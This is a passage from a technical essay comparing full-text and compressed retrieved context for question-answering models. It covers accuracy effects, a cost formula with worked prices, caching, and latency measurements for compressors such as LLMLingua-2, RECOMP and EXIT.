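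That experiment gave the long-context readers every necessary article plus 20 others, about 63,000 tokens in all, while the retriever had to search 609 articles. It therefore measures what the search misses and can't show which form of the same evidence is easier to read. None of these studies tested a compressor that had received all the passages. Their results still matter for compression, because any step that selects text before it reaches the reader can drop the second of two facts needed to answer the question.

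Full text also has a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. When a better reader model comes out, a system that sends full text gets the whole improvement immediately, while one with a compressor may get only a quarter of it, as happened with RECOMP on HotpotQA, until someone retests or retrains the compressor.

### The case for compression

In the same results, compression helps when the reader is weak, and weak readers are often the cheap ones. RECOMP's sentences raised the worst reader's score on HotpotQA by 23.8 points, and BRIEF-Pro's summaries raised the scores of two small readers by about seven points each on multi-step questions. Even if distractors stop harming frontier models, that won't help someone who has to run an 8-billion-parameter model on local hardware.

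Compression may also help when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that removing the most distracting passages added at most 2% more right answers when a relevant passage was present. When no relevant passage was present, removing them halved the number of wrong answers, because the reader model more often declined to answer. Most tests of compression score only right answers and would miss this benefit. An evaluator should include questions that the passages can't answer and count wrong answers separately from refusals.

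Banerjee and colleagues' finding about missed chunks can also support compression. If a search must return 200 results to find every fact, but the reader handles 20 passages well and 200 badly, the system needs a step between search and reader that reduces the text. The test at equal length can show whether a compressor or a reranker does this better.

### What compression costs

Let N be the number of retrieved tokens, r the compression ratio and p the reader's price per input token. The compressor charges i for each token it reads and o for each token it writes. The reader's answer costs about the same either way, so the comparison is between

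full text: N × p

compressed text: N × i + (N / r) × (o + p)

and compression is cheaper when r is greater than (o + p) / (p − i). With Claude Fable 5.2 as the reader and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the compressor, at the prices given earlier, the threshold is 8.5 / 7.9, or 1.08, so any useful compression ratio saves money.

The money compression saves has to be weighed against the correct answers it loses. Twenty passages of 141 tokens cost 2.3 cents per question in full and 0.4 cents when compressed by a factor of 6. If compression lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, as EXIT did on Natural Questions, using the full text costs about 96 cents for each additional correct answer. With a hundred passages and the same loss of accuracy, it costs about $4.80. A law firm could easily justify either price, but a free quiz app could not.

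Caching can make full text cheaper than summaries. Many providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed exactly the same text. This helps most when many questions share the same documents, such as one set of manuals. A summary written for each question gets no discount because it is new every time. With the same two models and a ratio of 6, full text becomes cheaper once cached tokens cost less than 19% of the normal price. In ordinary retrieval, the passages and their order change with each question, so there is seldom any cached text to reuse.

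An agent that keeps its evidence in the prompt over many steps can cache it whether or not it is compressed. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the agent takes 20 steps, a million tokens of evidence cost $23.20 in full and $4.05 compressed. The discount lowers the cost of each step but barely changes the ratio between the two costs, and compression saves about three times as much in total as it would over a single step.

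### Speed

Compression reduces the time the reader spends processing its prompt but not the time it spends writing the answer, so it saves a smaller share of the total time as answers get longer. The compressor also adds a delay, because it has to finish before the reader can start.

Kummer and colleagues measured both sides of this trade in more than 30,000 runs. Compressing with LLMLingua-2 on an A100, a data-centre GPU, took up to about three seconds for the longest prompts, of 48,000 tokens. The original LLMLingua, which uses a much larger model, took as long as 21 seconds. How much time that saved depended mainly on the software that ran the reader. These are the changes in the time until the first word of the answer:

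| Reader and serving software | Effect of LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Hugging Face Transformers | 3 to 4 times as fast above 2,000 tokens, at ratios of 5 or more |
| Mistral 7B, vLLM | Slower up to 4,000 tokens, at ratios up to 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vLLM | Up to 1.4 times as fast at 16,000 tokens, no gain or slightly slower up to 1,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's service | No reliable gain, and sometimes less than half as fast with long prompts |

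vLLM is designed to serve models efficiently, while Transformers is a general-purpose library. A large speed-up in a paper may therefore say more about slow serving software than about the compressor. Kummer and colleagues conclude that, with optimised software, compression gave no substantial improvement for single requests. A server that handles many requests together has more to gain, as Provence's tests with 256 questions at a time showed.

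The delays added by other compressors vary widely. With ten passages, Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for RECOMP's selector, 3.9 for EXIT and 12.8 for FaviComp, which rewrites the passages. They note that interactive services often aim to start answering within 0.2 seconds. EXIT's developers reported less than a second per question, including the reader model's time, but they used only five passages, so these figures don't transfer well between set-ups.

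Kummer and colleagues tested only token pruning. With written summaries, the delay also depends on how the system divides the work. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, a single summary of 470 tokens takes 4.7 seconds. Twenty summaries of about 24 tokens each, written at the same time, take about a quarter of a second plus the time to read the passages. The reader must wait for the slowest of the twenty, so a builder should record the delay for the slowest few per cent of requests as well as the average.
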